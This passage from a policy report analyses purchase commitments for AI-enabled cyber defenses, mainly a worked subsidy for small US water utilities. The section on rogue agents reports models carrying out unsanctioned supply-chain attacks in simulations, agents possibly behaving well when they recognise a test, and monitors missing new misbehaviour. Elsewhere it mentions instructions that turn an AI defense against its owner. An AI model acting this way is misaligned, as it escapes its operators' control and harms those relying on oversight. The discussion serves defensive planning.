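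The foundation could afford a purchase commitment. A pledge the size of the donors' original $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines would be 6% of the $25 billion, and the foundation would pay only as suppliers delivered. A private foundation also doesn't depend on annual votes in Congress or on elections.

But the $25 billion is only what the foundation expects to spend, and a supplier could not enforce it. Much of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, a stake that Pathways AI puts at $180 billion based on a price investors paid in 2026. If an AI-enabled attack caused great damage, public anger or new laws could drive down the value of AI companies just when a defense was most needed. A supplier should therefore ask the foundation to sell some shares at the start and put the proceeds in escrow, as Kremer and colleagues assume in their model.

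The foundation also has an interest in which AI models a defensive tool uses. If it bought security tools, some suppliers would build them on OpenAI's models and others on competitors' models. An independent body would therefore have to run the tests, as an independent committee did for the pneumococcal vaccines.

#### British procurement schemes

Britain already has several programs that pay for AI or cyber defense.

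| Program | Money | What it pays for | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme | £180 million | Developing and testing prototypes | First two contracts, December 2026 |
| Programme FRONTIER, Ministry of Defence | About £100 million, starting with about £8 million | AI tools that are ready or nearly ready | Advance notice to suppliers, July 2026 |
| AI biosecurity laboratory | £100 million, plus up to £200 million in kind from OpenAI and Anthropic | Research | Announced October 2026 |
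| Cyber Accelerator Programme | Sum not announced in the tender notice | Partnerships between small security companies and public bodies | Tender, October 2026 |

The laboratory is an example of push funding. The two AI companies are contributing credits and access to their models instead of cash (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The accelerator is meant to make public bodies more confident about buying from small security companies (Find Tender, *Invitation to Tender*, 2026). This could help a later purchase commitment, but the accelerator itself includes no commitment to buy anything.

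The Sovereign AI scheme is also mostly push funding. It pays companies to develop and test technology before it is ready for sale, and lets them keep the intellectual property. Contracts run from £250,000 to £10 million, with most expected to be £1–3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups*. Some companies can receive money upfront (UK government, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*), which would have helped a company like VaxGen.

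One of the scheme's four opening challenges, set with the National Cyber Security Centre, is defensive. It is for companies to propose ways to assess and reduce the risks of AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes the goal as an "evidence-based, operational, and ideally automated risk management approach" for heads of security. That description is specific enough for a research contract, but a buyer and seller could argue for years over whether a finished product met it.

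Neither of the first two contracts came from that challenge. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) reports that Arondite won £3.1 million to let the armed forces switch between AI models, and Doubleword won £2 million to make government AI cheaper to run.

By contrast, the Ministry of Defence is seeking AI tools that can start reducing the risk of cyberattack on military networks within months. Its notice of planned purchases, *Programme Frontier*, rules out proposals to develop new capabilities, and officials plan to favor tools under British control. Bidders will have to show a measurable reduction in risk, and products that only help staff understand the risk will score lower. This requirement is close to Ee and Kraprayoon's performance thresholds, but the ministry would be buying products that mostly exist already, through an ordinary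 competition, and the notice does not commit it to buying anything.

A company with a promising prototype could therefore win development money from Sovereign AI and still have no guaranteed customer. Achaogen was in the same position when it finished its antibiotic with BARDA's help. The Ministry of Defence might buy the finished tool but is not obliged to, and a water company would have to pay for its own. The government could link the two programs by promising to place an order of a stated size for any tool that passed an agreed test.

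None of these programs or proposals includes a signed promise to buy an AI-enabled defense that does not yet exist. The chip contracts come closest, but the companies that won them can also sell to a large private market.

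## A purchase commitment for an AI-enabled defense, worked through

Small American water utilities are a useful test of whether a purchase commitment could produce an AI-enabled defense, because they are badly exposed and few can pay for protection. About 45,000 water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and another 4,500 are medium-sized, according to Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026). About 80% of US systems lack basic security practices. Joshua Corman, a security researcher who works with utilities, told Congress in *Research-Driven Resilience* (2026) that private companies are unlikely to develop solutions because the utilities have so little money.

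Suppose the US government promised to subsidize automated patching and monitoring for 50,000 of these systems over three years. All the prices, costs and performance thresholds in this example are invented.

### Declaring the threat

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could issue a finding about attacks on water systems, similar to the material threat determinations behind BioShield's purchases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees water utilities, would advise CISA.

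CISA would have plenty of evidence. In May 2026, Corman said that attackers had not yet exploited water utilities' weaknesses on a large scale. On July 30, the FBI and EPA warned of attacks in at least seven states in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps. The attackers reached them directly over the internet and changed their addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some systems lost pressure or flooded. Abdullahi's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 exposed water systems that hackers had targeted that month.

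Those attackers used openings that anyone could find. AI agents have not yet exploited less obvious flaws at thousands of utilities at once, although *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a trend in that direction. The finding should cover this larger danger. The FBI saw attacks on only two models of controller, both made by Rockwell Automation, and a finding limited to those models would repeat the mistake of preparing for only one Ebola virus. The finding should also remain in force for the whole contract, so that a quiet year does not end the program.

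The EPA could not simply order utilities to install the tool. It lacks clear authority to impose broad cybersecurity rules, and it withdrew a 2023 attempt after industry opposition and legal challenges. Participation would have to be voluntary, which makes uptake the main financial risk.

### What the tool must do

A contract for automated patching alone would have done little about the July attacks. The FBI and EPA mostly recommend other measures: taking controllers off the public internet, setting strong passwords, restricting which devices can connect, and using the controller's key switch to block changes to its program. Manufacturers also stop patching discontinued devices, so hackers routinely target them. The product profile therefore has to cover several kinds of protection.

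| Requirement | Invented threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | No controller reachable directly from the internet a week after installation | The July attackers got in this way |
| Patching | Manufacturer's patch applied within 14 days, or the device isolated if there is no patch | Discontinued devices get no patches |
| Monitoring | Alert within 15 minutes of a change to a password, address or control program | The July attackers changed all three |
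| Reliability | At most one interruption to the water supply per 1,000 system-years | A faulty update could do as much harm as an attack |
| Limited powers | The tool cannot operate pumps or valves | A hacker who broke into the supplier could otherwise control thousands of plants |
| Staff time | No more than two hours a month | Some utilities have a single employee |

The tool should apply manufacturers' patches rather than write its own. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites warnings that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities in over 10% of cases. That risk may be tolerable in office software, where engineers can test and undo changes, but it is too high for equipment that keeps a town's water safe.

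The requirements do not mention AI. Some of the fixes Corman recommends involve no software, such as pressure arrestors, which are mechanical devices that stop surges from bursting pipes. A supplier that met the profile with firewalls and visiting technicians should receive the same payment as one that used AI. But the assumed running cost of $500 a year per system would not pay for many visits, so a supplier would probably need AI to do most of the monitoring and configuration.

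### Testing it before a large attack

An independent laboratory would build copies of typical small water plants, with the same aging controllers, and attack them with and without the tool installed. The attackers should include human experts and the most capable AI models, with the models' safeguards switched off.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, already runs similar tests with AI models as the attackers. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers chose not to plant any way to break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations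 must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

The result is limited partly because a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also acknowledges that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. A bank has all of these, so the result is weaker evidence about a bank. Many small water utilities have none of them, so the simulation is fairly realistic for them in that respect, but it models a company network and doesn't include pumps.

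To test a defense, the laboratory needs an attacker that almost always succeeds when the defense is absent. AISI's Cooling Tower, an industrial-control network, is closer to a water plant, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved it in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With that attacker, a useless tool would survive five attempts in a row about 17% of the time. If an attacker that always beats the undefended plant fails 60 times in a row against the tool, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the attacker's true success rate against the tool is below about 5%. Even if each run cost 100 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest, 60 runs would cost $300,000, or 0.1% of the promised subsidy.

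This confidence applies only to those attackers and those plants. Real utilities have forgotten modems and contractors who reuse passwords, so the government should also run a field trial. It could not equip 50,000 systems at once, so it could use a lottery to decide which go first. Suppose 10,000 utilities volunteer and half get the tool six months before the others. If hackers kept targeting about 100 of the 50,000 systems a month, they would target roughly 60 in each group over those six months, enough to reveal a large difference in how many lost control of their equipment. But July may have been an unusual month. If there were few attacks during the trial, the government would have only the laboratory evidence, as happened when the Marburg outbreak ended before the vaccine trial could show anything.

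Suppliers could submit a tool at any time within two years of the promise and try again if it failed, because a single early deadline would recreate VaxGen's problem.

### Why the promise must guarantee volume

The supplier would receive $2,300 a year for each protected system, with $2,000 from the subsidy and $300 from the utility. After the $500 running cost, it would keep $1,800. Serving 50,000 systems for three years makes 150,000 system-years, so the subsidy would total $300 million and the supplier's margin over running costs $270 million.

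Two companies each consider spending $40 million on a tool that has a 50% chance of passing the test. Each needs a margin of $80 million if it succeeds. If both pass and split the market, each earns $135 million when every utility joins but only $67.5 million when half join.

If a company's competitor fails, the company could serve every utility. The competitor fails half the time, so a successful company would earn about $101 million on average if half of utilities joined. On that basis, a company would invest if it expected at least 40% of utilities to join.

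A pilot with water utilities suggests that uptake could be much lower. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes the pilot, which offered free security training and coaching to up to 200 small and medium-sized utilities. The organizers telephoned more than 1,000 utilities, but only 72 began the program and 43 finished. Respondents to the institute's survey most often cited a lack of security staff and money as reasons they might not act on the training. An automated tool should take less staff time than the course, which lasted at least six weeks. Still, at 20% uptake a successful company would earn only about $40 million on average, half of what it needs.

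The government could therefore also pay for places that nobody fills. Suppose it guarantees each of the first two suppliers to pass the test 75,000 system-years and pays $1,000 for each one that utilities do not take up. If both suppliers pass:

| Share of systems that join | Each supplier's margin, no guarantee | Each supplier's margin, with guarantee | Government's total cost, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
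| None | $0 | $75 million | $150 million |
| 20% | $27 million | $87 million | $180 million |
| Half | $67.5 million | $105 million | $225 million |
| All | $135 million | $135 million | $300 million |

The guarantee nearly covers the $80 million even if no utility joins, and the total cost never exceeds $300 million. A supplier earns $800 more for a protected system than for an empty place, so it has a reason to recruit utilities. UNICEF's guarantee to GSK was proportionally much smaller, but GSK could expect steadier demand.

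The government might spend $150 million and protect nobody. It could reduce that risk by paying for empty places only if the supplier has offered installation to every utility on an agreed list and responded promptly to requests.

The design is also sensitive to labor costs. If each system needed an $800 technician visit every year, the supplier's margin would fall to $1,000 per system-year. Even at full uptake, two successful suppliers would then earn $75 million each, less than they need. The Cyber Readiness Institute recommends hands-on help, possibly through the technicians who already travel between rural utilities for the National Rural Water Association. Paying them $1,000 to install the tool at each site would add $50 million of push funding and could keep the suppliers' running costs low.

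A smaller program would be harder to finance. Corman's project concentrates on the 6,000 or so towns with hospitals, and most of those hospitals can operate for only two to four hours without water. Those towns would provide 18,000 system-years over three years. To earn $80 million each, two suppliers would need a margin of almost $8,900 per system-year, about five times the margin needed with 50,000 systems. For a group that small, the government would do better to pay for the development directly.

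### Payment and renewal

Congress would be the natural payer. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky describe a Senate bill that would dedicate $600 million a year to water cybersecurity, and the purchase commitment would take a sixth of that. But the president's request for fiscal 2027 included only $10 million for a program to make drinking-water systems more resilient, and cybersecurity is just one of that program's purposes. Congress would have to appropriate the full $300 million at the start and put it in escrow, with a cancellation fee, because suppliers have seen Congress take money back.

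Whether the program is worth $100 million a year depends on the kind of attack it prevents. If hackers kept targeting 100 systems a month, the government would spend about $83,000 per targeted system, or $167,000 per attack prevented if the tool stopped half of them. That is expensive for an attack that a crew can handle by running the pumps by hand, but cheap for one that would destroy pumps or force a hospital to evacuate. The program is therefore mostly insurance against a large coordinated attack, and nobody knows how likely one is.

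The government would pay every three months for systems that were connected and had passed a remote check. The $300 copayment would not reliably test quality, because a utility may drop a tool that wastes its time but cannot easily tell whether the tool would stop a skilled attacker. The laboratory would therefore repeat its tests every year with the latest models. A supplier that failed would have 60 days to fix the problem before payments stopped, and its customers could switch to the other supplier.

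After the third year, suppliers would have recovered their development costs and the subsidy could fall. Running the service for 50,000 systems costs $25 million a year and the utilities' fees cover $15 million, so a subsidy of at least $10 million a year would still be needed. The contract should fix the lower price for these later years at the outset, as the pneumococcal commitment fixed its tail price. It should also give the government the right to the software if a supplier went bankrupt or stopped providing the service.

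### Other defenses a government might buy

#### Proofs for shared software

Software proofs are much easier to specify and test. A proof can show that a program has a stated property for every input within stated limits, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its Claude model had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that many programs share). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs.

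The proofs started from existing tests that feed a library unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A test tries some inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them up to a limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, and that they apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

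This is close to ideal for a buyer. The project described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) produced more than any official could read, but an official needs to read only the statements that the supplier has to prove. The government can publish these statements before an attack and pay as soon as the checker accepts a proof. It does not need to judge the supplier's methods or guess how clever future attackers will be.

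The hard part is choosing statements worth proving. A supplier could satisfy a careless specification by removing useful functions, since a library that rejected every input would never crash. The buyer would have to require that the library still pass its ordinary tests. A proof that a program does not crash also does not show that it keeps passwords secret or runs safely on a different processor.

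Open-source software has no customer orders to top up, so the buyer could make a fixed payment for each proved library and a smaller one each time the supplier proves a new version. The buyer might start with libraries that many important systems contain. But Corman warns that nobody has a good record of which libraries are inside industrial controllers, so a water utility might not benefit for years, if at all.

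#### Outbreak detection

AI-assisted outbreak detection searches sources such as clinic records, laboratory results and news reports for early signs of an epidemic. A buyer can define success by how many days earlier the system raises an alarm than existing surveillance does, and by how many false alarms it raises.

The second measure, the false alarm rate, needs to be very low because real outbreaks are rare. Suppose a system checks 1,000 districts every week, or 52,000 times a year, and five real outbreaks occur in a year. With a false alarm rate of 1%, health officials would receive about 520 false alarms along with the five real ones, and would soon stop investigating. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.01%.

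Suppliers can prove much of this before a new pandemic. A laboratory can feed the system old health records one day at a time and see when it reacts. The test should use only outbreaks that occurred after the AI model's training ended, because the model may have learned about earlier ones. Measles, cholera and influenza also provide new tests every year. An unknown pathogen might produce an unfamiliar pattern, which the laboratory could partly imitate by adding invented cases to real data.

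The system can't find cases that no clinic records. Early in the Bundibugyo outbreak, suspected cases far outnumbered confirmed ones. Better software might have noticed the suspected cases sooner, but health workers would still have needed a laboratory test to identify the virus. A yearly fee, with deductions for false alarms, would make sense for a working detection service, but a government would also have to fund clinics and laboratories directly.

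#### Stopping rogue AI agents

A rogue AI agent is one that takes harmful actions its operators did not authorize. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. AISI has also reported unsanctioned behavior by an agent during one of its routine cyber tests. A buyer would therefore have some real examples to use in a specification.

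The defense is hard to test because it has to work against agents that do not exist yet. A monitor could catch every known kind of misbehavior and miss a new one. An agent might also recognize that it is in a simulation and behave well there. The testers could instruct a model to act as a hostile agent and see whether the defense stops it from escaping, but they could not be sure that it was trying as hard as a rogue agent would.

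Some components are easier to define. A buyer could pay for a system that cuts an agent's network access within a minute of an order, or for proof that software inside a sealed computing environment cannot reach the outside, and could test both now. Nobody could write a fair acceptance test for a general system that stops rogue agents, so research grants would be a better use of the money there.

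### Faster attackers and aging tools

AI capabilities could change a lot during a three-year contract. AISI measures the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete reliably, judged by how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its previous estimate was a doubling every eight months, and newer models have since exceeded both trends. Over three years, the slower trend would mean tasks about 23 times as long, and the faster one about 200 times. Cheap, openly available models are also getting closer to the best ones, and AISI found that the gap had become narrower than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025.

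This is a serious objection to any contract that specifies how a tool should work. The water contract instead specifies results, such as no exposed controllers, and lets suppliers replace their models at any time. The annual tests would use stronger attackers each year, but suppliers would be committing to a standard that rises by an unknown amount, as VaxGen did. The government could share this risk by agreeing in advance to pay part of the cost of any major redesign that a new test requires. It could also let a supplier leave without penalty after the first year.

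The original calculation omits the cost of keeping a tool current. If updates cost each supplier $10 million a year, the margin it needs over three years rises from $80 million to $110 million. When both suppliers succeed and half the utilities join, the guarantee brings each supplier only $105 million. Raising the payment for an empty place from $1,000 to $1,150 would cover the $5 million shortfall. A vaccine stockpile has a similar cost because doses expire, but a vaccine maker can produce the same dose again, while a security company has to keep redesigning its product.

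Attackers, unlike anthrax spores, can also study the defense. A hostile government could read the product profile and look for whatever it leaves out. CSIS describes attackers who feed an AI defense misleading data, or instructions that turn it against its owner. If every small utility ran the same tool, one such trick might work against all of them. The FBI and EPA noticed a similar weakness in July. Outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may have let attackers repeat their success.

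Keeping the test scenarios secret, having more than one supplier and denying the tool control of the pumps would all limit the damage. So would simpler protections. A pressure arrestor works regardless of the attacker's skill, and a crew that has practiced running the plant by hand can restore the water supply after the software fails. The commitment should not use up money that utilities need for these measures, especially since CSIS reports that the best results for AI-enabled defense still come from pilots and controlled settings.

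### Utilities that might get protection anyway

Large companies have begun to offer some of this protection for free. In August 2026 the Trump administration launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and several security companies are taking part, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Participating utilities are to receive full assessments and hands-on repairs as well as tools, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems.

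If companies extended that offer across the country, much of the $300 million would be wasted. How much depends on how many utilities would have been protected anyway. If a fifth would have been, the subsidy for each additional system-year rises from $2,000 to $2,500, which may still be acceptable. If four-fifths would have been, it rises to $10,000.

The training pilot suggests that free offers alone will reach only a minority of utilities. Companies may also lose interest once the attacks leave the news, and a six-month pilot can't show who will maintain the tools afterwards. Still, the government should wait for the Texas results, due around March 2027, before setting the size of the commitment. The design depends on how many utilities accept free help and how much labor each installation takes, and the results would show both. Waiting would delay the commitment by a few months, but the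 government could write the specification and build the test plants in the meantime.

The objection is stronger for larger customers. Banks and big technology companies already buy security tools, and AI companies have their own reasons to control their agents. Subsidies for them would mostly replace money they would have spent themselves.

### Suppliers that help create the risk

A purchase commitment could use public money to pay a leading AI company for a defense against attacks that its own models made easier. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote of the model that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level." OpenAI's definition of that level includes, for example, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Anthropic is in a similar position.

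Excluding these companies would weaken the defense, because smaller suppliers would probably build their tools on the same companies' models. A possible margin of $135 million is also too small to give a leading AI company much reason to make its models more dangerous. A more realistic worry is that the company would influence the test, for example by promoting scenarios that its tool handles well.

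The government could require any AI developer that benefits, directly or through a supplier, to give the testing laboratory early access to its new models with their safeguards off. The laboratory would then know what attackers might soon be able to do, and the annual test would improve. Each tool should also be able to run on at least two companies' models, so that a dispute with one developer would not leave thousands of utilities unprotected.

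Another option is to fund the commitment with a levy on AI developers, which would put some of the cost of the risk on the companies that create it. The levy would miss foreign developers and people who modify freely available models, and regulators would struggle to decide each company's share. But it could raise $100 million a year without precise shares, and taxpayers would not have to pay AI companies for protection against a risk those companies created.
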